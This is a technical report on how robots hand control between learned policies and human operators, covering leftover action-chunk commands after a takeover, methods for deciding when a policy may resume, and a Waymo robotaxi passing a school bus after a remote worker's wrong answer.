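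Learning one feature at a time can't help if the feature the person cares about is missing from the list. *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a woman who pushes a robot arm away because it is too close to her. The software has no feature for distance from people, but it does measure distance from the table. Her push also moves the robot's hand closer to the table, so the software infers that she wants the arm lower.

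Their remedy is to check whether the push was a sensible way to get the result that the software thinks the person wanted. If she had wanted the arm lower, she would have pushed down. She pushed mostly sideways, which is a lot of effort for a small change in height, so she probably wanted something else. The software calculates the smallest push that would have produced the same change in the features it knows, and compares it with the real one:

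β = k / 2(‖actual push‖² − ‖smallest push‖²)

Here k is the number of joint torques (seven for the arm in the study), and the double bars stand for the size of the push. Suppose the actual push has a size of 10. If she pushed almost straight down, the smallest push with the same effect might be 9.5, which gives a β of about 0.36. If she pushed sideways, a downward push of 4 might have been enough, which gives a β of about 0.04. A low β suggests that the push had nothing to do with any feature on the list.

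To decide when β is too low, Bobu and colleagues first recorded 12 people making deliberate corrections to an arm that did not learn. They then ran the calculation with different features removed from the list, so they knew which pushes the remaining features should explain. β was significantly higher for those pushes. The software uses these recordings to estimate the probability that a new push is relevant. It makes the full update if that probability is 1, no update if it is 0, and a partial update in between.

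They then tested the method with 12 participants, who did not know how either version worked. In two tasks, the software had the feature that participants were correcting, and the new method performed as well as the ordinary rule. In the other two, the feature was missing, and the arm's motion was significantly closer to the desired one with the new method (p = 0.001). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method, but did not rate the arm as significantly better at completing the task or understanding what they wanted.

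Those last ratings make sense from the point of view of the person pushing. When the software ignores a push, the weights and the plan stay the same, and the arm springs back to its old path. The arm no longer sinks towards the table, but it still comes too close to the woman who wanted more space. Unless something shows her that the software couldn't interpret her push, she will probably push again, harder.

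The check can also miss a push that it should have discounted. In a 2020 extension, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues point out that a person may want something outside the software's list of features while their push still fits a listed feature quite well. The software would then attribute the mismatch to clumsiness and learn the wrong lesson. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as engineers add features, even though the added features can help the software understand more pushes. They think that only many more corrections from the person would settle such cases, and they say that researchers still need to work out how a robot should tell people what it has learned.

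### Later work

The 2017 rule also treats each push as separate evidence, although someone who pushes an arm down and then outwards may mean both as one correction. Losey and colleagues note that Li and others extended the method to connected pushes in 2021.

Other researchers have tried to add the missing features. *Diagnosing and Augmenting Feature Representations* (2023) builds on the idea of learning only from corrections that the robot's software can explain with confidence. It uses the familiar example of coffee above a laptop to describe another way the software can go wrong. The software may have a feature for distance from objects, but if it learned that feature from examples unlike the present scene, it can still attribute the push to the wrong feature. In a related approach, the robot stops and asks the person to demonstrate the missing feature, then updates its weights to include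 it. This takes more of the person's time, but unlike discounting the push, it gives the arm a chance of doing what they wanted.

The evidence for all these methods comes from small experiments with few features, which is normal for the field. In Hagenow and colleagues' survey, 41 of the 195 papers on shared control had fewer than two participants, usually because they had no formal user study. Among studies with more than two, the median was 10 participants. Robots that give way to pushes remain common in research, and 24 of the surveyed papers used some form of compliance control.

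Language input might resolve some of the ambiguity. In the survey, people could control the robot with language in none of the papers from 2020 to 2022, one from 2023 and three from 2024. Someone who pulls a mug down and says "lower" has told the software which of the two changes they meant. The software would still need to have the right feature and connect the word to it.

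## Commands left over from before a human takeover

A robot that runs a learned policy has no stored path to return to after a human takeover, unlike a factory arm, but it may have leftover commands. The policy outputs commands in sequences called action chunks, and an operator may take over with a few seconds of a chunk still to run. When the operator hands back control, the robot's first movement depends on what the software does with those remaining commands.

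### From a camera image to a queue of commands

Several of the systems below run a policy called ACT, short for Action Chunking with Transformers. Zhao, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Fine-Grained Bimanual Manipulation with Low-Cost Hardware*, built it so that cheap arms could do delicate two-handed jobs such as slotting in a battery. To record training examples, a person teleoperates the robot with leader arms, and the software saves the leader arms' joint angles 50 times a second. In its simplest form, the trained policy then works as follows:

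1. The policy receives the current camera images and the robot's own joint angles.
2. It predicts the next k commands at once, each of which is a target angle for every joint.
3. The software puts the commands in a queue.
4. At each tick of the control clock, the software sends the next command to the motors, which turn the joints towards their targets.
5. When the queue runs out, the cycle starts again with new images.

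Zhao and colleagues trained their policy on the leader arms' joint angles because, as with impedance control, the motor pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. This lets the policy press a battery into its slot. It also means that if a target from before a takeover is still active and the operator has moved the arm away from it, the motor will push harder to return the arm to that target.

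Running each chunk to its end can make the motion jerky, because new images affect it only once every k commands. ACT therefore usually makes a new prediction at every tick. The chunks then overlap, so the software holds many predictions for the same moment and averages them with these weights:

w_i = exp(−m × i)

The oldest prediction has i = 0, so it always gets the largest weight. A smaller m makes the weights more equal, so new images affect the motion sooner.

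After a takeover, this averaging can mix old predictions into the new commands. Suppose that each chunk has 100 commands, m is 0.01, and the software stops counting ticks while the operator drives. The first command after the handback then averages 99 predictions from before the takeover with one new prediction, which gets 0.6% of the weight. At 30 commands a second, the new predictions make up half the weight after 2.1 seconds, and the last old one drops out after 3.3 seconds. If the software keeps counting during the takeover, the old predictions expire once the operator has driven for 3.3 seconds.

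Old information can also remain in the policy's memory. ACT predicts each chunk from only the current images and joint angles, but other policies use several recent images or carry a hidden state, a set of numbers summarising what the policy has processed so far. If the software records nothing while the operator drives, the arm and the objects seem to jump from one image to the next, and the training data may not include such jumps.

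### What 70 leftover commands would do

This hypothetical example is based on how queues work. It uses chunks of 100 commands at 30 a second, the settings *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) used for its ACT policies. A full chunk lasts 3.3 seconds. If an operator takes over after 30 commands, 70 are left, or 2.3 seconds of motion.

Suppose the chunk turns one joint from 0° to 50°, half a degree per command, and the software doesn't average predictions. The operator takes over when the joint is at 15°, turns it to 60° and lets go.

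| What the software does | First command after the handback | Joint angle when the old commands run out |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the queue, with commands as absolute positions | Go to 15.5° | 50° |
| Keeps the queue, with commands as relative movements | Turn another 0.5° | 95° |
| Clears the queue | None until the policy has processed a new image | No old commands to run |

If the leftover commands are absolute positions, the joint's first target is 44.5° behind it. The motor pushes hard to close the gap, and the arm swings back towards where the operator took over, as fast as its speed limit allows. It then repeats the motion she interrupted. Operators often take over because the next few commands look wrong, so this may be the motion she was trying to prevent.

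Relative movements produce no jump, which makes the error harder to notice. The joint continues smoothly from 60°, but every later position is 45° away from where the policy meant it to be, because that is how far she moved it. The joint may reach its mechanical limit or hit something. If the chunk also contains a command to close the gripper, the gripper closes at the right moment in the wrong place. (Some systems measure each movement from where the chunk began. If they keep that old starting point, the commands behave like absolute positions.)

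If the software clears the queue, the arm holds still for a fraction of a second and then follows a new chunk of actions that the policy has computed from the current scene. If the policy averages its predictions, the software has to clear the stored predictions too. The policy may still be unable to handle the new scene, and Tang and Zhi's AutoIntervene addresses the question of whether it can.

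Published accounts of leftover commands moving a real arm after a human takeover are scarce. The closest documented case comes from a simulator, and no person was driving. *Possible engine bug between trials*, a post on the Open Robotics forum, describes a simulated arm that lunged about 17 centimetres at the start of every trial. Between trials, the software switched off the arm's controller, moved the arm to its home position and switched the controller on again. The controller then pulled the arm back towards where it had been before the move. In one recording, the arm covered most of the distance within two seconds, before the policy had sent any commands.

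When the controller came on, it set its target to the arm's current position, but according to the user's diagnosis, it read that position before the simulator had finished moving the arm. A second user reported the same problem and found that it happened much less often when their own software did the reset and waited for the arm to settle. The same problem could occur at a handback if the software updates its target from a reading taken just before the operator's last movement.

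### Going back to an earlier state

*Rewind-IL* (Zheng, Seenivasan and colleagues, 2026) clears the old commands and also moves the arm before the policy restarts. It is designed for policies that fail partway through a task and then continue as if they had not failed.

Before the robot starts work, a video-interpreting model identifies moments in the training demonstrations from which the robot could safely start again, such as just after the gripper has closed on an object. The software stores the policy's internal summary of the image at each checkpoint. During the task, it keeps track of which checkpoint the current scene resembles most and records the arm's position at the closest match.

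The software detects failures by comparing each new chunk with the averaged plan from one tick earlier. The two cover almost the same period, so they should nearly agree. If their squared difference exceeds a threshold, which Zheng and colleagues set from ten successful runs, the software treats this as a failure. The arm then returns directly to the latest suitable checkpoint, and the software empties the store of averaged predictions and the action queue before the policy starts again.

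Zheng and colleagues tested this on two small arms with six tasks, such as putting a hammer in a drawer, and ran each task 20 times per condition. Without interference, average success rose from 66.7% with ACT alone to 80.0% with *Rewind-IL*. In a harder test, a person nudged objects or reopened drawers until some step visibly failed. ACT alone succeeded in 18.3% of these runs, compared with 76.7% for *Rewind-IL*. Towel folding improved the least, from 20% to 55%, probably because the policy's predictions for soft cloth are inconsistent with one another even when nothing has gone wrong.

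Success depended mostly on where the arm restarted. When the arm went back only until the warning signal cleared, success under interference was 20.8%, hardly better than with no recovery. Zheng and colleagues attribute this to the arm stopping on the same path that led to the failure. Changing the failure detector but keeping the same checkpoints lowered success much less, to 67.5%. But every version of *Rewind-IL* that returned to a checkpoint also cleared the old commands, so the results don't show how much the clearing contributed.

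The person in these tests moved the objects but never drove the arm, and a human takeover would raise further problems. Rewinding returns the arm to its earlier position but doesn't move the objects back. If an operator has already placed the hammer in the drawer, the arm may return to the spot where it was about to pick the hammer up. The software can choose only checkpoints already recorded in the current run, so it can't skip ahead to a step the operator completed unless it keeps tracking while she drives. Zheng and colleagues list checking the scene before recovery as future work. The direct return also assumes a clear path, which was true on their table but might not be after someone has opened a cupboard door.

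An operator who has just steered the arm to a good position may also be surprised to see it retreat, unless she knows about the checkpoint.

### Holding still until the scene clears

*PATCH* does almost the opposite. When something blocks the arm's way, the arm stops where it is, keeps its policy and stored commands, and resumes without a reset once the obstruction has gone.

The software uses the current chunk to predict where the gripper will go and marks that path as a strip in an overhead camera's view. It also predicts how the strip should look in normal operation. If the strip looks different for long enough, and the robot's own movement doesn't explain the difference, the arm stops. A second robot arm can then clear the obstruction, or the first arm can if its gripper is free. The design also allows for calling a person, though Zhou and colleagues demonstrated only robots clearing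 the obstruction.

In 400 recorded clips, *PATCH* detected 97% of the obstacles that stayed in the arm's way. It raised a false alarm in 7% of the clips where a hand or towel entered the area and then left. A simpler monitor that used the same kind of image features but ignored the arm's planned path raised a false alarm in 97% of those clips.

Zhou and colleagues then compared three monitors on real robot arms, with 20 disturbances for each. One was modelled on FIPER, an earlier method for predicting robot failures. Another sent each image over the internet to GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model.

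| Monitor | Signalled the obstruction correctly | Recognised that it had gone | Task completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FIPER-style | 16 of 20 | 7 of 20 | 6 of 20 |
| GPT-4o | 17 of 20 | 4 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| *PATCH* | 18 of 20 | 18 of 20 | 17 of 20 |

All three detected trouble fairly well, but they differed widely in how well they recognised that it was over, which the software must do before a handback. GPT-4o was also slow, taking 2.85 seconds per answer. At 30 commands a second, the arm could execute 85 commands in that time, more than the 70 left over in the example above.

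Keeping the old commands is reasonable here because the arm has not moved. The next absolute position in the queue is still close to the arm, and a relative movement still starts from the right place. The same would be true if a person removed the obstacle by hand. But if the person drove the arm, the stored commands would no longer match its position, and checking the overhead view for a clear path would not detect the mismatch.

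The memory in *PATCH* could also cause trouble after human help. While an obstacle is in the way, the software fills that part of its memory with what it expected to see, so that it doesn't come to treat the obstacle as normal. This works well for a stray towel, but if an operator deliberately leaves a door open across the arm's path, the software might keep treating the door as an obstruction, and the arm might never resume. Zhou and colleagues did not test lasting changes like this.

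### What real-time chunking freezes

Large policies raise a further problem because they take longer to compute a chunk than the robot takes to execute one command. The robot can either pause between chunks or keep executing the old chunk while the policy computes the next. *Real-Time Execution of Action Chunking Flow Policies* (Black, Galliker and Levine, 2025) introduced real-time chunking, which takes the second approach and makes the two chunks join smoothly.

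In Black and colleagues' robot tests, each chunk had 50 commands, executed at 50 a second, and the policy needed a little over a tenth of a second to produce a new chunk. In that time, the robot executed about six more commands from the old one. The software treats those six as "frozen" because no replacement can arrive before the robot executes them. It starts the new chunk with those same six commands and generates the rest to follow on from them, much as image software fills in a missing part of a photograph. A slower policy freezes more commands. Black and colleagues cite a model that needs 321 milliseconds, which would freeze 16 at this rate.

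The old chunk also influences the new one beyond the frozen part. Each position in the new chunk has a weight that sets how strongly the software steers it towards the old command for the same moment. If the software starts a new chunk every 25 commands, the formula gives a weight of 1 to the first six commands, 0.88 to the seventh, 0.19 to the sixteenth and zero from the twenty-sixth onwards. Without this fading, the new chunk sometimes switched to a different way of doing the task and changed direction abruptly.

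Black and colleagues compared real-time chunking with other methods on six two-armed tasks, including lighting a candle with a match, in 480 runs that took 28 hours in total. Real-time chunking worked equally well with 100 and 200 milliseconds of added delay, whereas robots that paused between chunks got steadily slower as the delay increased. With the added delay, two versions of ACT-style averaging shook the arms so badly that they triggered the robot's protective stop. Averaging two good plans can produce a bad one. If the old chunk moves the arm over an obstacle and the new one moves it under, the average may move the arm into the obstacle.

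None of these tests included a human takeover, and the published algorithm has no step for one, so this account of a handback is again derived rather than tested. The frozen commands were certain to run only if nobody intervened. If the software pauses when the operator takes over and later continues as though no time had passed, about six old commands still run before a new chunk can replace them. They last only 0.12 seconds, but if they specify absolute positions, they move the arm back towards where it was before the takeover. The policy uses a new image for the next chunk, but the software steers the start of that chunk to fit the old commands, so the old plan affects the arm for about half a second.

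With real-time chunking, the software therefore has to both empty the queue and compute the first chunk after the handback without using the previous chunk. On arms that can hold their position, the only drawback is a short pause.

Clearing the queue at the takeover may not be enough to keep out old commands. The policy runs in the background, and the algorithm switches to each new chunk as soon as it is ready. If the policy is computing when the operator takes over, a chunk based on an image from before the takeover can arrive a tenth of a second after the queue is cleared and fill it again. To prevent this, the software can discard any unfinished prediction at the takeover, or clear everything again at the handback.

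Other methods that compute and execute commands at the same time carry commands over similarly. *Real-Time Robot Execution with Masked Action Chunking* (2026) notes that when there is a delay, the first commands the robot executes after each switch come from the previous chunk.

### What LeRobot resets

LeRobot, an open-source robot-learning library from the AI company Hugging Face, can run ACT as well as larger policies with real-time chunking. It also has a mode that lets an operator interrupt a policy to correct it. According to Hugging Face's *Human-In-the-Loop Data Collection*, the operator first pauses the policy, and the robot holds its position. She then takes control, brings the arm back to a good state, demonstrates the correct movement and hands control back. The policy resumes "from the current state".

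That phrase suggests a new prediction from new images, but the guide doesn't specify whether the software clears the queue, the averaged predictions or the previous chunk that real-time chunking uses. The guide also advises operators to finish the current step of the task before they return control, so any commands left over from that step would repeat work already done.

Hugging Face's *Policy Deployment (lerobot-rollout)* describes a default "smooth handover" setting that prevents sudden jumps during the pause and the start of a correction, when the operator takes over. It mentions no equivalent for when control returns to the policy. In a separate mode for long unattended recordings, the software keeps the policy's hidden state and the real-time chunking queue from one recording to the next, because the robot keeps working between them.

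*Clear action queue when environment is reset* (Soare, 2024) added a function to LeRobot in March 2024 that empties the action queue, with a note that other code should call it whenever the environment is reset. In the correction mode, the robot continues the same run after each handback without a reset, so following that note alone would not clear the queue at a handback. The library has changed a great deal since then, and its present code may well clear the queue at some other point.

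An engineer can test whether a robot keeps old commands by pausing the policy partway through an action chunk, moving the arm a few centimetres and resuming at low speed. If the first commands logged after resuming match those still queued when the policy paused, the software has kept them.

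## Deciding when a learned policy may take control back

Once the software clears any queued commands, a learned policy restarts from a fresh image, but it may still be unable to handle the scene. In most systems, the operator judges by eye whether it can.

### Leaving the decision to the operator

*Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) describes Sirius, a system in which an operator watches a robot arm and steps in when it seems about to fail. She steers the arm with a SpaceMouse, a desktop controller that senses movement and rotation in every direction. When she judges that the robot can continue, she stops moving the controller, and the policy resumes. A separate button pauses the robot. If she stops to think without pressing it, she will presumably hand back control by accident.

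*Real-Time Operator Takeover for Visuomotor Diffusion Policy Training* (Ingelhag, Munkeby and colleagues, 2025) instead uses the trigger of a virtual-reality controller. The robot scoops rice from one bowl into another. The operator holds the trigger while she steers and releases it to return control when she thinks the policy can manage. But when she records the original training demonstrations, releasing the trigger only stops the arm so that she can reposition her hand. After dozens of demonstrations, she could easily release it out of habit during a takeover.

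In both systems, the operator's corrections become training data for the next policy. Ingelhag and colleagues trained one policy on 20 full demonstrations and 40 corrections, and another on 60 full demonstrations. The first moved an average of 49.2 grams of rice in 45 seconds and the second 41.0 grams, although the first policy's recordings were only about half as long in total. So letting an operator choose when to hand back control can produce good training data. Neither experiment was designed to measure how often operators returned control too early. Liu and colleagues also used only one operator for each task, and they note that their results may reflect that person's skill and tolerance for risk.

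*LazyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna et al., 2021) points out that an operator who decides when to return control has to guess how the robot will behave afterwards. A position that looks fine to her may be unlike anything in the policy's training data.

Experience seems to improve this guess. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (Jiang, Sikka and colleagues, 2026), 27 people supervised a simulated tracked robot as it explored four tunnel systems. In each one, the robot got stuck or took a poor route at a place the researchers had chosen. Participants could intervene once by placing a waypoint, which set the robot's destination and heading. The simulation stopped there, and the researchers later ran it forward to measure how much ground the robot covered. Placing a waypoint is advice rather than teleoperation, but the study shows that where a person sends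 a robot affects what its software does next.

Most participants put the waypoint close to the robot, whatever their experience, but the direction mattered more. Experienced operators pointed the robot away from trouble, while the others often pointed it the wrong way and caused detours. In one scenario, they sent it into a narrow tunnel. The robot covered significantly more ground after help from experienced or intermediate operators than from novices. The novices' help was not significantly better than no help, and in one scenario the robot did better alone than with human intervention.

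The novices did not seem to know this. They rated their confidence at 7.0 out of 10 on average, compared with 6.8 for experienced operators and 4.2 for intermediates. The study included only five experienced operators, and eight of the 27 participants gave no confidence rating. Participants also never saw what the robot did after their intervention, so they could not learn from it. Still, the results suggest that an operator's confidence is a poor test of whether a robot is ready to take control back.

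### Finding the step to resume from

An operator may also do part of the robot's job. Suppose a robot has to pack a cup in three steps: open the box, put the cup in and close the lid. Its gripper slips off the lid during the first step, and the operator takes over. She opens the box and puts the cup in too. If the software resumes from the step where it stopped, it will try to open a box that is already open.

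Researchers at the Stanford Research Institute had a solution to this problem in the early 1970s. Their wheeled robot Shakey pushed boxes between rooms, using one program, STRIPS, to make plans and another, PLANEX, to carry them out. *Monitored Execution of Robot Plans Produced by STRIPS* (Fikes, 1971) describes an early version of PLANEX. *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans* (Fikes, Hart and Nilsson, 1972) explains how to store a plan in a "triangle table", which records what each step needs and which earlier step provides it.

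From this table, PLANEX can read off a kernel for every step. A kernel is the set of conditions that must already be true for the robot to start at that step and finish the whole task. It can be worked out backwards from the goal:

kernel of a step = the conditions that step needs + any conditions in the next step's kernel that the step does not bring about itself

For the cup, the kernels are as follows:

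| Where the robot could resume | What must already be true |
|---|---|
| Nothing left to do | Cup in the box, lid closed |
| Step 3: close the lid | Cup in the box, lid open, gripper empty |
| Step 2: put the cup in | Cup on the table, lid open, gripper empty |
| Step 1: open the box | Cup on the table, lid closed, gripper empty |

PLANEX searches from the top of this list and stops at the first row in which every condition is true. After the operator has opened the box and packed the cup, the first row fails because the lid is open. The second row holds, so the robot closes the lid. If she had opened the box but not packed the cup, the robot would resume at step 2.

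If the operator returns control with the cup still in the gripper, no row holds. PLANEX then calls STRIPS to make a short plan that would make one of the rows hold, such as putting the cup back on the table. Searching for a row that holds also handles failed actions. If the robot tries to open the box and the lid stays closed, the last row still holds and the robot tries again.

The kernels matter because the conditions for the next step can be met even when performing it won't achieve the goal. To close the lid, the robot needs only an open lid and an empty gripper. If PLANEX checked only those conditions, it could choose step 3 while the cup was still on the table, and the robot would close an empty box. The kernel for step 3 also includes "cup in the box" because the goal requires the cup to be there and closing the lid won't put it there.

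Fikes works through a longer example in which Shakey has to push three boxes together. The robot's stored map shows the first box in the wrong place. When the robot finds nothing there, it takes a picture and corrects the map, which now shows the first box already beside the second. PLANEX therefore skips the push that would have brought them together. No operator intervenes in this example, but the software would do the same if one had moved the box.

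The example also shows the method's main weakness. PLANEX checks its conditions against the stored map, which shows a closed door as open, so the robot sets off and detects the error only when it arrives. After a takeover, the software would need to update this map before searching the table. Like the NASA group's checks, it would miss any change that nobody had anticipated.

Nilsson (1985), in *Triangle Tables*, returned to the idea as a possible basis for a general robot-programming language because the reasons for it still seemed relevant to him. But a typical learned policy has no list of steps or conditions for PLANEX to search, so its software needs some other evidence that the policy is ready to take control back.

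### Why a familiar scene is not enough

One possibility is to check whether the scene resembles the training data. Biré, Kobanda and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Active Imitation Learning with Random Network Distillation*, did this with a method called RND-DAgger, which they tested on two video games and a simulated running robot. It uses two neural networks. The first has random settings that never change, and the second learns to reproduce the first one's output on the training data. The software then measures how far apart the two outputs are:

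novelty = ‖output of the fixed network − output of the trained network‖²

The trained network does well in situations like those it has practised on and badly in others, so a large error suggests an unfamiliar situation. The expert takes over when this measure of novelty rises above a threshold. The policy gets control back once novelty has stayed below the same threshold for a set number of consecutive readings.

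However, as in the mug task, similar views can call for different actions. In the packing task, if the cameras can't see the cup, an empty gripper above an open box looks almost the same before and after the cup goes in. A policy about to close an empty box would therefore pass the novelty check.

Ingelhag and colleagues found a similar limitation with the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an observation is from the average of the training data, relative to how much those data vary. In one trial, the distance peaked at about 160 when the spoon got stuck outside the bowl, so it was useful for spotting serious trouble. But it barely distinguished the policy that moved 49.2 grams of rice from the one that moved 41.0 grams. It also jumped when the arm stopped suddenly and shook the camera, which could cause false readings around a handback.

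Hoque and colleagues' LazyDAgger instead measures the difference between the operator's actions and those the policy would have taken. It returns control to the policy when the difference falls below a threshold. This threshold is stricter than the one for requesting help, so that control does not keep switching back and forth. Engineers call such a gap hysteresis. In simulations, LazyDAgger switched control 60% less often than an earlier method, SafeDAgger.

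In LazyDAgger's simulated locomotion tests, the "supervisor" was another trained program. Biré and colleagues object that people are less consistent in how they respond to the same situation. For example, an operator might move the gripper round the left side of a cup when the policy would go round the right. Both routes might be fine, but the software would measure a large disagreement and leave the operator in control.

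### How AutoIntervene judges the policy's next move

Tang and Zhi's AutoIntervene, a preprint from August 2026, uses both the scene and the policy's proposed movement to decide when the policy may take control back. It compares that movement with recordings of successful runs, so the operator doesn't have to be moving the same way at that moment.

The software first builds a memory from the recordings used to train the policy, initially 30 demonstrations for each task. For almost every moment in each recording, it stores a numerical summary of the three camera views and the 40 commands that followed. During a takeover, it then works as follows:

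1. The policy keeps predicting action chunks in the background while the operator moves the arms. The software evaluates these predictions 30 times a second.
2. The software compares the current images with every moment in its memory, from all phases of the task. It scores each moment by its worst-matching camera view, so a good overhead match can't hide a bad one at the wrist. It keeps the 16 most similar moments.
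3. It compares the first 40 commands in the policy's chunk with the commands recorded at those moments. It does this separately for each arm, finds the three closest matches for each, and uses the arm whose matches are worse.
4. It calculates two scores from those three matches. Visual support is their average image similarity. Action risk is the average difference between the proposed and recorded commands, smoothed over the last five evaluations.
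5. If visual support is high enough and action risk is low enough twice in a row, the policy takes control.

The difference between two sets of commands is

distance = ‖(proposed commands − recorded commands) / σ‖

where σ is how much each command normally varies in the recordings. Dividing by σ means that a small error in a joint that hardly ever moves can count as much as a larger error in one that moves a lot.

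The search covers every phase because the operator may have finished part of the task. If she has packed the cup, the images and the policy's proposal can match the end of a successful recording, even though the takeover began near the start. Once the policy is in control, the software searches only moments near or ahead of the current one, because the task should now be moving forward step by step and a match from a different phase would be misleading.

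Tang and Zhi set the thresholds using six successful demonstrations kept out of the training data. They calculated both scores throughout these demonstrations and set each handback threshold so that about 70% of the scores passed. The thresholds for staying in control are looser and let about 95% pass, so a policy has to do better to regain control than to keep it. The software recalculates all the thresholds whenever the policy is retrained, because the new policy makes different predictions.

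Requiring two passing evaluations in a row can filter out a momentary fluctuation in the scores, and it adds very little delay because the evaluations are only a thirtieth of a second apart. But if the operator pauses somewhere that resembles a successful run, the policy may take control before she has finished.

Unlike PLANEX, AutoIntervene also does not check whether the earlier steps are complete. Suppose again that the cup is hidden from the cameras and the policy proposes to close an empty box. Many successful recordings end with a similar view and the same movement, so the proposal could pass on both scores. Comparing actions helps when the policy proposes something unusual for the scene, but not when it has mistaken one normal phase of the task for another. Tang and Zhi's handback test did not cover this case.

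### Testing the handback

For the test, Tang and Zhi had the robot open a lidded box. In ten runs they moved the box 5 centimetres, so the robot failed to grasp the lid. A good monitor would give control to the operator and return it to the policy after she had put the box back and guided the gripper to the lid. They also did ten normal runs, in which the policy needed no help. Each run ended when the robot finished, after 60 seconds, or after five exchanges of control.

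The evaluation measured the recall and precision of the monitor's handbacks. Recall is the share of opportunities for a valid handback that the monitor took, counting only runs in which it had correctly called the operator first. Precision is the share of all its handbacks that were valid.

| Monitor | Handback recall | Handback precision | Normal runs with a needless takeover |
|---|---|---|---|
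| AutoIntervene | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0% |
| AutoIntervene without the action score | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0% |
| RND-DAgger, 30 familiar readings in a row | 0.75 | 0.12 | 90% |
| RND-DAgger, 5 familiar readings in a row | 0.00 | 0.00 | 90% |
| LazyDAgger | 0.00 | None made | 80% |

LazyDAgger never returned control to the policy because the operator's movements and the policy's proposals remained too different throughout the recovery. RND-DAgger had the opposite problem because it used the same threshold in both directions, so a slight rise in novelty after a handback could immediately return control to the operator. The rates for the version with 30 readings are consistent with all ten runs reaching the limit of five exchanges and only six of the 50 handbacks being valid.

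The result without the action score is the best evidence that a familiar scene is not enough to justify a handback. The rates imply that this version made nine handbacks, five of them valid. According to Tang and Zhi, the images can look normal again before the policy's proposed movement does, and the action score prevents the handback until then. The visual score is also necessary. Without it, the software never called the operator when the box moved, because the policy kept proposing movements that were normal for a box in the usual place.

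These results come from one part of one task, with ten disturbed runs per method. A monitor that gets all ten right could still plausibly have a true failure rate as high as one in four. Tang and Zhi also adapted the earlier methods to their robot themselves, following the published rules for setting the thresholds. Both methods interrupted most of the normal runs, which suggests that those thresholds did not suit this robot. Better tuning might have narrowed the gap.

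Tang and Zhi also defined a valid handback themselves. The operator had to restore the box and bring the gripper to the lid, even if the policy could have coped sooner, but the robot did not have to open the lid afterwards. AutoIntervene searches every phase of the task so that it can resume at a later step. The test did not show whether it can do this, because the operator put things back as they had been and did not complete any of the robot's steps.

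### Comparison with manual switching

Tang and Zhi then compared AutoIntervene with an operator who decided herself when to take over and when to return control. They used seven tasks, including folding towels and packing boxes. After each of two rounds of practice, they retrained the policy on the operator's corrections. They then ran each task 25 times to measure how often the robot completed it without help.

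| Training | Average success | Extra recording time per task |
|---|---|---|
| Original 30 demonstrations | 30.9% | None |
| Ten more full demonstrations | 56.0% | About 466 seconds |
| Corrections with manual switching | 68.6% | 180 seconds |
| Corrections with AutoIntervene | 80.0% | 123 seconds |

AutoIntervene did better than manual switching on five tasks and worse on two, by one run each. Tang and Zhi think that operators tended to return control late, so their recordings included movements the policy could already do. Training on these extra movements diluted the useful corrections.

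The comparison supports automatic switching as a way to collect training data, but it is weaker evidence about surprises. It did not count late handbacks, which waste the operator's time, or early ones, which can cause an accident. AutoIntervene also chose when each takeover began, so the handback rule may account for only part of the improvement.

Automatic handback may make surprises more likely for the operator. In Sirius, she chooses to stop moving the controller, but AutoIntervene passes control to the policy while she is still holding the leader arms. The arms follow the policy's commands whenever it is in control, so they may start to move in her hands. This fits Woods and Sarter's first condition for an automation surprise, because the software acts without an instruction from her. Tang and Zhi measured task success and operator time, but not whether operators expected the handback.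 A system could reduce this risk by waiting for the operator to confirm after both scores have passed, though she would then have to judge the timing again.

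## A robotaxi that passed a school bus after a wrong remote answer

When a driverless taxi's software is unsure what its cameras show, it can send a question to a remote worker, whose answer may decide whether the car moves. In Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026, a car run by Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, stopped for a school bus as the law requires. It then drove past the bus after a remote worker gave a wrong answer.

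### The stop on East Oltorf Street

NTSB published a preliminary account on 3 March 2026, drawing on video of the incident. At about 7:55 a.m. a westbound school bus had stopped in the right-hand lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up children. Its red lights were strobing, and it had extended two stop arms, which are hinged stop signs, on the driver's side. The road has two through lanes in each direction and no central divider. It was daylight, with clear weather and a dry road. Events then followed in this order:

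1. The Waymo, which had nobody in it, approached from the opposite direction and stopped. No other vehicle had yet stopped for the bus.
2. Three cars passed the bus in the lane beside it.
3. The Waymo's software sent a prompt to remote assistance: "is this a school bus with active signals?"
4. Another car passed in the lane to the Waymo's right.
5. A remote assistance agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No".
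6. The Waymo drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out, and so did the car behind it.

Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none of them crashed.

Shepardson (2026) reported for Reuters, in *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents*, that the passing cars prompted the software to send its question. The NTSB gives only the order of events, so the cars may have been the cause, but nobody has established that. Software could reasonably treat moving traffic as a sign that a bus isn't loading. If it did so here, the other drivers' offences cast doubt on a correct decision.

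### A factual question that also gave permission

NTSB classes the exchange as remote assistance, so the handback came when the waiting car acted on the answer.

As far as the published facts show, the software interpreted the answer correctly. It received a "No" to its query about whether the signals were active, and the car passed the bus, which would have been lawful if the signals had been off. This is the same kind of failure as the kitchen operator's wrong answer about the cupboard door. Clearing old commands would not have stopped the car from passing the bus, because the false information was the newest it had.

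By answering "No" to a factual question, the remote agent also allowed the car to move off. An agent who thinks the job is to describe a picture may take less care than one who is deciding whether a car should drive past children. The question also combined two facts, whether the vehicle was a school bus and whether its signals were on. The agent could have mistaken the bus for another kind of vehicle, or recognised it and missed the signals, and the one-word answer doesn't show which.

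A wrong "Yes" would have kept an empty car waiting until the bus left or somebody corrected the answer, while the wrong "No" sent the car past a bus that was loading children. The software therefore needs much stronger evidence to move than to stay stopped.

How much a single "No" should change the software's estimate depends on how sure it was beforehand. Suppose that the cameras put the chance of active signals at a, and that agents give the wrong answer 2% of the time, whatever the signals are doing. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence:

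chance that the signals are on after a "No" = 0.02a / (0.02a + 0.98(1 − a))

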